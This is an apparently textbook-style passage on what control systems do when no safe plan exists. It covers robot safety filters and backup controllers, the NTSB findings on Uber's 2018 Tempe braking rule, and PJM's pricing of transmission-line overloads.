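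The percentages count dropped constraints and don't measure how far the robot went into a zone. Progress towards the goal ranked above avoidance, as in the TierCEM experiments, and here it was a hard constraint, so the controller would enter a zone rather than fall behind schedule. This would be unacceptable if the zones represented people. The algorithms return the list of constraints in force, so a robot could report which zones it had stopped avoiding.

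### Too little power or opposing constraints

A filter can lack a solution because the motors are too weak or because its conditions pull in opposite directions. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, developed a certificate that separates these causes. It gives each condition a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes

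reserve = min over weights [ weighted sum of the terms that do not depend on the command + the most the motors can add to that sum ]

They call the first part demand and the second supply. The filter has a solution exactly when the reserve is zero or more. The reserve equals the best achievable margin of the filter's conditions, and the weights that produce it show which conditions conflict.

For the two walls with *a* = 1, the conditions are *u* − 0.5 ≥ 0 and −*u* − 0.5 ≥ 0. Weighting each by one half cancels *u* and leaves −0.5. The supply is zero, so a stronger motor wouldn't help. Without the right wall, the only condition is *u* − 0.5 ≥ 0, which requires a velocity of at least 0.5 metres per second. If the motor can supply only 0.4, the reserve is −0.1. A motor that reached 0.6 would raise the reserve to +0.1.

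Sah and Keshavan prove that, for the standard form of these filters, tuning rates such as *a* can change the demand but not the supply. This result is useful for diagnosis, but it doesn't show that changing a rate makes the robot safe. Raising *a* from 1 to 3 increases the reserve between the walls from −0.5 to +0.5, but doesn't slow the walls. Sah and Keshavan acknowledge that the certificate describes one instant and doesn't imply feasibility later.

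They also state that extra power can always help if every robot can push in any direction. This is true of robots that only have to avoid one another, because they can all spread out. The robot between the walls also meets the condition, since it can move both ways along its line, but extra power doesn't help it because the walls don't move.

To test the diagnosis, they simulated groups of 6 to 16 vehicles that could accelerate only along their own heading, and collected 52 conflicts. Each involved between 8 and 78 pairs of vehicles that had to keep apart. The certificate's weights identified 1.4 pairs on average. Relaxing the identified pair's constraint restored feasibility in 94 per cent of the conflicts, compared with 4 to 6 per cent for simpler rules such as relaxing the closest pair. In the three remaining conflicts, a second group of constraints was also incompatible. Because the two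 vehicles may collide once their constraint is relaxed, an engineer can use the result to locate the problem, but it doesn't justify letting the robots ignore the pair. All 52 conflicts had some supply, so the experiment didn't test cases where no amount of power would be enough.

The same mathematics helps robots divide shared constraints when each runs its own filter. Suppose two robots must together contribute 1 unit of avoidance, and one can supply 0.2 while the other can supply 1. An equal split requires 0.5 from each, which the weaker robot can't deliver. A split of 0.1 and 0.9 leaves both with a margin of 0.1. Sah and Keshavan find the split that maximises the smallest margin by solving a linear program at every step. They compared this method with two simpler rules in 160 random tasks for vehicles of equal power and 160 for vehicles of different power. These are the results for the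 mixed groups.

| How the vehicles divided each constraint | Steps with an infeasible filter | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 51.0% | 118 of 160 |
| By capability | 49.2% | 121 of 160 |
| By the linear program | 6.2% | 24 of 160 |

A single filter with control of all the vehicles was infeasible in 5.6 per cent of steps, so most of the conflicts under the simpler rules came from the way those rules divided the work. The linear program needs the positions and speeds of all the vehicles, so a computer still has to collect them. Violations also occurred in 15 per cent of runs, which is far too often for real vehicles, and hardware tests are still to come.

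If no split works, the algorithm applies the commands that maximise the worst margin, which is a least-violation answer. In 87 further runs, 4.3 per cent of steps were infeasible with this method, compared with 6.1 per cent when each vehicle relaxed its own constraints. The algorithm also reports the conflicting constraints and the vehicles whose extra power would help, so the violation isn't hidden. It should report only that no split works, because the vehicles may still have a safe joint command that no division of the constraints allows.

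### A backup action that engineers check in advance

All these methods look for a command after the conflict has arisen. A designer can instead prepare a backup and keep the robot where the backup still works. An early form of this idea is the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They designed it so that factories could install new control software without shutting down, even if the software contained errors. They divided the states of a plant into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. Their safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state.

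Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with sorting. A fast program, which nobody has been able to verify, sorts a list, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. In a physical system, it may be impossible to check whether a command is correct, but a monitor can check whether the simple controller could still recover from the resulting state. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest.

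Kim and colleagues define a suitable backup exactly. Like a predictive controller, it needs a terminal set, which the system must never leave while the backup is in control. The backup must also bring the system into this set from a region around it within a fixed time, without breaking a safety limit on the way.

For example, a cart is travelling towards a wall at 2 metres per second. It can brake at 2 metres per second squared and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Its backup is full braking, and its terminal set is standing still in front of the wall. Stopping takes 1 second and 1 metre. When the cart is 1.2 metres from the wall, the filter checks whether it could drive on for one more step and then brake in time. It would start to brake at 1 metre and stop in time, so the filter lets it continue. At 1 metre the same check fails, because the cart would start to brake at 0.8 metres. The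 filter therefore brakes now, which the previous check showed to be safe.

This procedure is called model predictive shielding. Its safety argument resembles the one for recursive feasibility in predictive control, since every accepted step leaves a valid plan for the next. The guarantee holds only if the cart starts in a recoverable state and the model is correct. If worn brakes slow the cart at only 1.6 metres per second squared, it needs 1.25 metres to stop and will hit the wall. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tightens the constraints to allow for disturbances, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) deals with errors in the estimated state.

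A backup can also keep the quadratic program feasible. A backup control barrier function requires every predicted margin along the backup's path to satisfy a condition like the one on *h*. The backup's own command satisfies these conditions whenever the robot is in a state from which the backup works, so the program has at least one solution and can search for one closer to the proposed command. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes this as inheriting feasibility from the backup controller, and *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) gives a proof that covers motor limits. In practice, the filter can check the path only at a finite number of points.

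Kim and colleagues note that these filters may be too cautious and interfere with a safe command, because they check whether the backup would work rather than whether the task software would cause harm. A short time limit for the backup makes this worse. If the cart's filter predicted only half a second ahead, it would accept speeds of no more than 1 metre per second, since braking from 2 metres per second takes a full second.

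The backup also depends on the software around it. Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, the simple controller runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the designers assumed. A braking routine that shares an overloaded processor with the task software might fail all three.

### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is a natural backup for the cart because a stationary cart stays safe in front of a stationary wall. Between the closing walls, a stopped cart will be hit. A stopped robot may also be hit in the experiment by Rousseas and colleagues, where the moving zones are faster than the robot and can run over it wherever it stops.

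Suppose the robot between the walls can leave through a gap at its side in 0.3 seconds. This exit would be a valid backup if the robot started in time. If the robot waits for its filter to become infeasible, it has 1 second left at *a* = 1, a third of a second at *a* = 3, and 0.2 seconds at *a* = 5, which is too short. A filter that checks the exit at every step would get the robot out in time for any value of *a*, as long as it could predict the walls' movement.

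Stopping can also be safe in one place and unsafe a metre further on. Suppose a warehouse robot has to cross a forklift lane that will be clear for the next five seconds. The robot may drive through the lane but must not stop in it, so the lane can't be part of the terminal set. Model predictive shielding considers only a switch to braking after the next step. As the robot approaches, that switch would leave it standing in the lane, so the filter stops it at the edge even though it has time to cross. Another method, gatekeeper, tries many switching times and uses the latest one that works, so it can let the robot cross first and brake on the other side. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the task software in control wherever model predictive shielding does, and sometimes where it doesn't.

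Some systems cannot stop safely. An aircraft in flight needs a backup that keeps it flying, and Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller is complex and was new with that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws that had been in service for more than 25 years. Sha requires the normal controller to keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilise.

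The algorithms that Kim and colleagues compare return a command without a message that the backup has taken over. An engineer might therefore mistake a robot that stops at the same lane every few minutes for one with a slow motor. Logging each takeover, with the predicted limit that triggered it, would show whether the route, the speed or the backup needs to change. Neither the backup nor the log helps if a hazard appears when the robot is already outside the region from which the backup can keep it safe, as when a vehicle detects a pedestrian too late to brake.

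## The 2018 Tempe crash: a braking plan that could not meet its limits

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. By the time its software recognised that she was in the car's path, no braking plan within the software's limits could prevent the collision. In that situation, the software was designed to give an alert and slow the car gradually instead of braking hard.

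The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, documented the crash in two reports. *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the software, and *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) adds evidence about the operator and the company.

### The braking rule

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. It drove itself on mapped routes while an operator in the driver's seat watched the road. The software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required either of two things:

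- braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or about 0.71 g
- changing the braking force faster than 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³), a rate that engineers call jerk

An emergency was therefore an infeasible problem by definition, since no braking plan could respect both caps and avoid the collision. The software responded in three steps:

1. It held back the planned braking for one second, a step called action suppression. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. No alert sounded at this point.
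2. If the hazard remained but braking within the caps could now prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as necessary, up to the caps.
3. If braking within the caps could not prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and started a gradual slowdown. It did not use the maximum permitted braking just to make the impact less severe.

If a car drives on for a second without braking, it normally needs to brake even harder afterwards. Step 2 could therefore apply only if something had changed, for example if the pedestrian had moved or the software had corrected its estimate of her path.

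Step 3 is harder to justify, because braking at 7 m/s² would not have broken the cap. The least-violation answer was to brake as hard as the caps allowed, so that the car hit the pedestrian at the lowest possible speed. A gradual slowdown is equally good only if a collision at 10 mph counts as just as bad as one at 40.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms, in which the software detects a hazard that doesn't exist and the car makes an extreme manoeuvre. A car that brakes hard without warning may be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times while the cars were driving themselves, though the NTSB does not say whether sudden braking played a part. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable from a technical point of view in a system still under development.

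But the concern about false alarms supports the first step better than the third. A hazard still present after a second of checking is less likely to be false, yet that was when the design ruled out hard braking.

### From first detection to impact

The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. The times are in seconds before impact.

| Time | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
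|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
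| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends; alert sounds; software plans a slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator turns the wheel and takes control |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle or a bicycle. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object while she walked steadily across the road. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. It also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk,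 although Uber trained its operators to expect them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the planner had a solution, but it relied on an incorrect prediction that the pedestrian's path would not cross the car's. The software calculated its margins from that predicted path, so a negative margin could not have warned anyone earlier. The car recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip.

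### The operator and the probable cause

The operator was in effect the system's backup controller in emergencies that exceeded the caps, but Uber did little to check that she was ready to act. Its cars had a camera facing the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails.

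The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. Contributing factors were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

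The NTSB concluded that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads, but it did not include this rule in the probable cause. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The rule mattered only because the software and the operator had missed earlier chances to stop.

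### What harder braking could have achieved

The NTSB's reports do not estimate the impact speed under a different braking rule, but the recorded speeds allow a rough calculation. The calculation ignores any brake delay and assumes the car kept going straight.

When suppression began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.22 metres per second. It slowed slightly over the remaining 1.2 seconds and covered about 22 metres. The constant braking needed to stop within that distance is

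19.22² ÷ (2 × 22) ≈ 8.4 m/s²

This is above the cap of 7, so the problem was infeasible under Uber's rule. Braking at 7 m/s² from that instant would have left a speed of

√(19.22² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 7.8 metres per second, or about 18 mph

But the second cap would have kept the car from reaching 7 m/s² at once. If braking starts from zero and grows by 5 m/s² every second, the speed after *t* seconds is 19.22 − 2.5*t*², and the distance covered is 19.22*t* − 0.83*t*³. The car covers 22 metres in about 1.22 seconds and is still travelling at 15.5 metres per second, or about 35 mph. The table compares these results with some alternatives. The last column shows how much less kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed, the car would have carried into the impact.

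| Response from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed | Energy compared with the actual crash |
|---|---|---|
| What the car did (recorded) | 39 mph | 100% |
| One second of suppression, then 7 m/s² at once | 37 mph | 92% |
| Braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph | 79% |
| Braking that builds up at 20 m/s³ to 7 m/s² | 23 mph | 35% |
| 7 m/s² at once | 18 mph | 20% |

The second row shows that permitting hard braking after the suppression would have achieved very little, because only about 3.5 metres remained by then. Removing the suppression but keeping the cap on jerk would have helped only slightly more, because braking under that cap takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time left. A large reduction in speed would have required both an immediate response and a higher limit on jerk.

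The 35 mph figure is somewhat too high. The car was already slowing at about 1.2 m/s² for a planned right turn, and if its braking had increased from that rate, the impact speed would have been about 30 mph.

The caps made the problem infeasible slightly before the car's physical braking limit would have. Police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s², which would stop it from 43 mph in 20.5 metres. That leaves 1.5 metres to spare, but a brake delay of less than a tenth of a second would have used it up, so a car without the caps might still not have stopped in time.

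If the software had responded earlier, the car could have stopped without exceeding either cap. Stopping within both caps from just under 45 mph takes about 42 metres, and the test car was that far away about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that point, the software still predicted that the object it had classified as a bicycle would stay in the next lane.

Braking also delays the car's arrival, which gives a pedestrian more time to move out of its path. Braking at 7 m/s² would have made the car reach Herzberg about 0.4 seconds later, enough for a person walking at 1.4 metres per second to cover another 0.6 metres. The impact speeds in the table are calculated as if she would still have been in its path.

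Volvo's simulation of its own emergency braking system shows how much this can matter. Uber switched that system off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. In the simulation, Volvo's system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, because slowing down gave her time to get past, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in a good result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

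### Why the alert could not replace braking

The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 3.5 metres from Herzberg. The operator had already looked up, so her steering was probably a response to what she saw. She turned the wheel about a second after looking up and did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact. Even if the alert had sounded at the start of the suppression, a similar reaction time would have left her only about 0.2 seconds to steer or brake.

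In the simulation, Volvo's collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, which might have been early enough for a person to respond. Once there is too little time for that, the system needs to take the least-violation action itself. It can still sound the alert, but the braking should not depend on it.

Action suppression was in effect a persistence rule, because the hazard had to last for a second before the system responded. Uber applied the same delay to the alert and the braking. A false alert can distract an operator, and frequent ones lead to alert fatigue, but it doesn't make the car stop suddenly in traffic. The system could have alerted the operator immediately and used the second only to check whether braking was justified. Instead, it used a silent fallback for that second, continuing without a valid plan and without alerting the operator.

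The one-second delay took up five-sixths of the time between recognition and impact. A rule that shortened the delay as the time to collision fell would have kept some protection against false alarms without giving up most of the remaining braking distance.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with a different design. The software no longer suppresses braking in an emergency, and it brakes to reduce the severity of a crash it cannot prevent. Uber also raised the cap on jerk from 5 to 20 m/s³. If the cap on deceleration stayed at 7 m/s², the table gives an estimated impact speed of about 23 mph for this combination.

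Other changes made such emergencies less likely. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and it allows for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between Uber's system and Volvo's emergency braking, which now stays on. Uber also put a second person back in the car and added a camera system that chimes when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

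Uber replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software and reported that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It would have started to brake more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to stop gently. This suggests that better prediction would have helped more than any change to the emergency rule, though Uber's engineers knew this case in detail when they ran the test.

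Uber also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed the suppression. That result covers only speeds of up to 25 mph on a single one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Uber had also changed several other parts of the software, which may have reduced false alarms on their own. So the result doesn't show that suppression was unnecessary at 45 mph, where unexpected hard braking is also more dangerous.

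### What current rules require

When the NTSB published its findings in 2019, the United States had no federal safety standard for automated driving systems or automatic emergency braking. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, with support from the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries voted on identical rules under two international agreements. Members of the older agreement have six months from 30 July to object, according to a United Nations notice (2026). The regulation will then take effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

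Manufacturers will have to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. Its driving must also match or exceed that of a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a news agency report. Neither report mentions a specific duty to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The comparison with a human arguably implies one, because a competent driver who cannot stop in time still brakes hard. Uber's old rule would be hard to defend under that standard.

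The European Union has a stricter rule for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires such a car to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path ahead. It also requires the car to stay within 30 kilometres per hour and adapt its speed in anticipation of hazards. These limits make the requirement much easier to meet. Braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour stops in about 5 metres, compared with 26 metres at 43 mph.

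Someone could still step out from behind a pillar 3 metres ahead of a car at that speed. The regulation's section on emergencies in valet parking only requires the car to avoid collisions, and has no rule for when it can't. Parking systems must also meet the EU's general specifications for automated driving, but the manufacturer still has to program a response for this case. If the manufacturer treats avoidance as all or nothing, as Uber did, the car could meet the requirement in every test and still brake too gently when a collision is unavoidable.

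## The PJM electricity market: from raising the limit to pricing the violation

When no valid plan exists, an electricity grid usually has more time than the 1.2 seconds Uber's software had left, because a power line can carry somewhat more than its limit for a while. PJM runs the grid in thirteen Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern US states and the District of Columbia. When PJM's market software can't keep a line within its limit, the software plans for an overload and puts a high price on it. Before February 2019, the software raised the limit instead, and the resulting prices understated the problem.

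### How a full line affects the price

Generators offer power to PJM at prices they choose. For each five-minute interval, an optimiser picks the cheapest combination that meets demand, keeps enough capacity in reserve and stays within the limits of the transmission lines. PJM's *Proposed Amendment to the Transmission Constraint Penalty Factor* (2022), a filing with its federal regulator, explains that when a line is full, the cheapest power can no longer reach the customers beyond it, so the optimiser has to pick a more expensive generator closer to them.

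The marginal value of a line's limit is the extra cost of taking one more megawatt (MW) off the line. In linear programming, this is the limit's dual value. It affects the wholesale price at each location, which is the sum of an energy price, a charge for losses and a congestion price. PJM multiplies the line's marginal value by a distribution factor to get the congestion price. The factor measures how much the flow on the line changes when a generator at that location produces one more megawatt. If several lines are full, PJM adds up the products.

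The penalty factor is the cost the software assigns to each megawatt of overload, normally $2,000 per megawatt-hour in the real-time market. It is therefore the most PJM will pay to prevent each megawatt of overload.

This ceiling is easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose that energy costs $30 per megawatt-hour and an idle generator offers power at $530. Because of the generator's position on the grid, each megawatt it produces takes only 0.2 MW off the full line. Taking 1 MW off the line would therefore require 5 MW from this generator at an extra cost of $500 each, or $2,500 in total. That is more than the penalty factor, so the software leaves the generator off and accepts the overload even though a valid plan exists. In the same way, a predictive controller will violate a soft limit if the penalty weight is too low. PJM may raise the factor for a line in this situation. Its tariff, the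 rulebook that the regulator approves, sets the new value by a formula that would give $2,500 here.

### Raising the limit until a plan fits

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity prices in the United States, describes the earlier practice in its *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2019). If the software could not keep a line within its limit at a cost below the penalty factor, it applied "constraint relaxation logic", which raised the limit by the amount of the excess flow so that the plan satisfied every limit, including the raised one.

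The numbers in this example are invented. A line with a limit of 100 MW supplies a town. With every useful local generator running, the flow is still 108 MW. The last of these generators costs $180 per megawatt-hour more than power from outside, and each megawatt it produces takes a full megawatt off the line. The old logic raises the limit to 108 MW and solves again. Raising the limit by one more megawatt would let the last generator produce a megawatt less and save $180, so the marginal value is $180. Under the rule that replaced it, the marginal value is $2,000. If power from outside costs $30, the price in the town is $210 under the old logic and $2,030 under the new rule. In both cases, the same generators run and the line carries 108 MW.

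The software would also report a value of $180 on an ordinary day, with the line at exactly 100 MW and the same generator partly loaded, so somebody who saw only the price could not tell the two days apart. Worse, the price could fall as the situation deteriorated. Suppose the town also has a standby generator that can remove the last 8 MW at a cost of $1,900 per megawatt-hour, and that it breaks down.

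| Situation | Flow on the line | Marginal value, old logic | Marginal value, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 MW | $180 | $180 |
| High demand, standby generator running | 100 MW | $1,900 | $1,900 |
| High demand, standby generator broken | 108 MW | $180 | $2,000 |

Under the old logic, the breakdown cuts the marginal value by more than 90 per cent at the moment when the line becomes overloaded.

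PJM told FERC that prices produced by relaxing a limit could understate how severe a constraint was, and that they did not give investors in lines and power plants the information they needed. Traders and consultants knew about the practice and complained about it. But it was a silent fallback in the sense that the price for any particular interval did not show whether the software had changed a limit to produce it.

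### Order 844 and PJM's new rule

In April 2018, FERC issued Order 844, whose formal title begins *Uplift Cost Allocation and Transparency in Markets Operated by Regional Transmission Organizations* (2018). PJM and the New England grid operator did not even state their penalty factors in their tariffs at the time. The order requires every operator under FERC's authority to publish three things there:

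- the values of its penalty factors
- the circumstances, if any, in which they can set prices
- any procedure for changing them temporarily, which must include notice to the market as soon as practicable

During the consultation, several organisations asked FERC to go further. Potomac Economics, a consultancy that monitors electricity markets, described the reversal shown in the last two rows of the table. With a penalty factor of $1,000, a line that a $999 generator can just keep within its limit has a marginal value of $999, while a line that cannot be kept within its limit may have a much lower marginal value after relaxation. Potomac Economics wanted FERC to require that the penalty factor set the marginal value whenever a line exceeds its limit, and PJM's market monitor agreed. XO Energy, a trading firm, argued that relaxation masks the violation.

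FERC declined, because the order was meant to make existing practices transparent. An operator could therefore comply by stating in its tariff that it would keep raising limits. That would have helped somewhat, because traders would have known the rule, but they still could not have told from a price of $180 whether the operator had used it.

PJM changed the practice as well as disclosing it. In November 2018, it proposed to remove the relaxation logic and let the penalty factor set the marginal value in the real-time market. FERC accepted the proposal in January 2019, and it took effect on 1 February. PJM said it had set its default factors high enough for the software to consider every generator physically available before accepting an overload.

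The market monitor, an independent company called Monitoring Analytics, supported the change but had three objections. The first was that PJM had not committed to a deadline for announcing temporary changes to the factors. PJM intended to announce them by the next business day but wanted flexibility in case something unforeseen prevented it. FERC sided with PJM because Order 844 required notice "as soon as practicable" and set no deadline.

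The monitor also objected that PJM would still be able to relax limits on lines it manages jointly with a neighbouring grid. It thought PJM should not copy a neighbour's inefficient pricing. FERC allowed the exception because PJM's agreements with its neighbours provide for it, and because prices should be consistent on both sides of a border. PJM could use the exception only if the neighbour agreed, and expected to need it rarely once the Midwestern operator, MISO, had updated its software later in 2019. FERC's answer is reasonable for a transition, but prices at a border can still be based on a relaxed limit.

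The third objection concerned the size of the factors. The software also has a penalty for running short of reserves, which it trades off against the penalty for overloading a line. If a missing megawatt of reserves costs $1,000 and a megawatt of overload costs $2,000, the software will use up reserves to relieve the line. The monitor wanted PJM to set the factors with this trade-off in mind. FERC considered historical experience a good enough basis for setting them, but encouraged PJM to keep improving its method.

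### The Northern Neck, January 2022

The hardest test of the new rule came on the Northern Neck, a peninsula in Virginia that normally gets its power through three transmission lines. On 5 January 2022, the Lanexa line went out of service for a rebuild that PJM expected to last until about December 2023. On cold mornings, the other two lines could not supply the peninsula within their limits, even when the only available local generators, a set of small combustion turbines, were all running.

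The price therefore reached the penalty factor 334 times in two weeks, according to the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the dispute, *Citadel FNGE Ltd. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023). That is about 8 per cent of all five-minute intervals, or 28 hours in total. Prices also swung widely within a day. On 14 January, the congestion price reached $2,000 in several intervals before dawn and disappeared during most of the daylight hours, partly because solar panels on the peninsula reduced demand for power from the grid.

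High prices are supposed to bring more supply or less demand, but here almost nobody could respond. The turbines were already running. Customers who had signed up to reduce their consumption on request could cut a total of 0.1 MW, and PJM estimated that it would need more than 1,000 times as much.

### What the control room could do

PJM's operators use a separate Energy Management System, rather than prices, to detect trouble on a line. Its model estimates the present state of the grid and calculates what would happen if a component failed, because grid operators plan for the failure of any single component. On the Northern Neck, the limit applied to the flow that a line would carry after such a failure, so the software could report a violation, and charge $2,000 for it, while the line was carrying a safe amount of power.

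PJM's filing describes the steps available to the operators:

1. They run all the local turbines.
2. If the predicted flow after a failure is still above the line's emergency rating, they issue a load relief warning. This is a plan to disconnect some customers, which they carry out only if the failure happens.
3. If the predicted flow comes close to a further threshold, the load-dump rating, they open a switch that cuts the weakest of the routes into the peninsula.

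The third step ends the overload by stopping the flow of power on the overloaded path. It also leaves the peninsula with fewer connections, so another failure could cause an uncontrolled blackout. Once the switch is open, the constraint no longer limits the optimiser's plan or adds to the price. Somebody watching only the price would see it drop from $2,000 and might conclude that the danger had passed, even though the operators had just accepted a greater risk of a blackout.

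A penalty price is a poor substitute for an operator's alarm, even when it works as designed. It measures how costly the optimiser's constraints are, but some of the operators' most serious actions remove a constraint altogether, so the price no longer reflects it.

### PJM's case for suspending the price

On 31 January, less than four weeks after the outage began, PJM asked FERC to suspend the penalty price on the Northern Neck until the rebuild was complete. The tariff let PJM lower a penalty factor on its own only if cheaper generators could provide enough relief, and here they could not.

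PJM argued that the price could not achieve either of its purposes. In the short run, there was no spare supply and hardly any flexible demand. In the long run, the peninsula needed a stronger line, and PJM and the local utility, Dominion, were already building one, which was the reason for the outage. A new power plant usually takes years to plan and build. Even if one were finished within two years, it would relieve the line, and the high price meant to pay for it would disappear.

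The last point is weaker than PJM suggests, because any project that fully relieves a line also removes the penalty price there. If that were enough reason to suspend the price, it would apply everywhere. The stronger argument is that the shortage had a known end date, so an investor would have had at most two years to recover the cost of equipment that might last for decades.

As a remedy, PJM proposed setting the line's limit in the software at a level where the turbines' own offers would determine the congestion price. This was essentially the relaxation logic it had abandoned three years earlier, now applied to a single peninsula. The important difference in reporting was that PJM wrote the exception into the tariff, which named the lines it covered and said it would end when the rebuild was finished. Traders therefore knew that a moderate price on the Northern Neck no longer meant that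 the lines were within their limits. PJM also said that operators would keep all their means of protecting the grid.

FERC approved the request on 18 February 2022. It found that the penalty price raised costs without a commensurate benefit.

### Danly's dissents and the early line work

One commissioner, James Danly, disagreed. In Danly (2022), *Commissioner James Danly Statement*, he wrote that he suspected FERC of permitting scarcity pricing in the rules and then abolishing it as soon as a real shortage raised prices. He accepted that high prices for their own sake would be unjust, but said these prices were high because PJM could not resolve the constraint. He doubted that three weeks was long enough to conclude that nobody would respond. He also worried that if FERC cancels high prices whenever they appear, investors will stop counting on them, and high prices will no longer attract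 investment in other places where people could respond.

Danly also noticed a problem with the wording of the new rule, which refers to the offers of the resources "being used to control the constraint". He pointed out that if the turbines could control it, the penalty factor would not apply. The phrase makes it sound as if the turbines are controlling the overloaded line, and relaxed prices can cause the same misunderstanding.

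Later events made his objection about timing look stronger. Two segments of the Harmony Village line, one of the two remaining routes into the peninsula, were due for an upgrade. On 10 February, while the penalty price still applied, PJM told the parties that Dominion had proposed to bring the upgrade forward and finish it by the end of May. FERC considered the plan too speculative to take into account. Dominion did the work between 28 March and 26 April, with the Lanexa line temporarily back in service.

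By May, PJM reported that the work had significantly reduced congestion and that there had been none since 15 March. On 31 May, FERC nevertheless refused to restore the penalty price, because high demand in summer or winter might still trigger it. In a second dissent, Danly argued that FERC should not need a guarantee against future congestion before applying the market's normal rules.

The upgrade can't explain all of the drop in congestion, because congestion had already stopped about two weeks before the work began. PJM attributed this partly to milder weather and lower demand. But congestion stayed lower after the Lanexa line went out of service again, which suggests that the upgrade did help. If Danly was right that the problem was largely over, restoring the price at that point would have cost customers little. If he was wrong, they would have paid $2,000 again in the next cold spell,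 with no more ability to respond than in January.

### The appeal

Citadel FNGE, an energy trading firm, challenged the suspension in court. Traders like Citadel can buy financial transmission rights, which pay the holder the congestion cost between two points on the grid. Utilities use these rights to insure against congestion, but traders use them to bet on it, and a lower congestion price can reduce their payment.

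In July 2023, the appeal court upheld FERC's decision by two votes to one. Citadel had argued that FERC should have calculated how much the penalty factor raised customers' bills. The effect on bills was certainly diluted, because residents pay an average of prices over a wider zone. The majority held that FERC didn't need a figure. FERC had objected to the price increase because it served no purpose, which the judges summarised as "all pain and no gain", and such an increase can be unjust however small it is.

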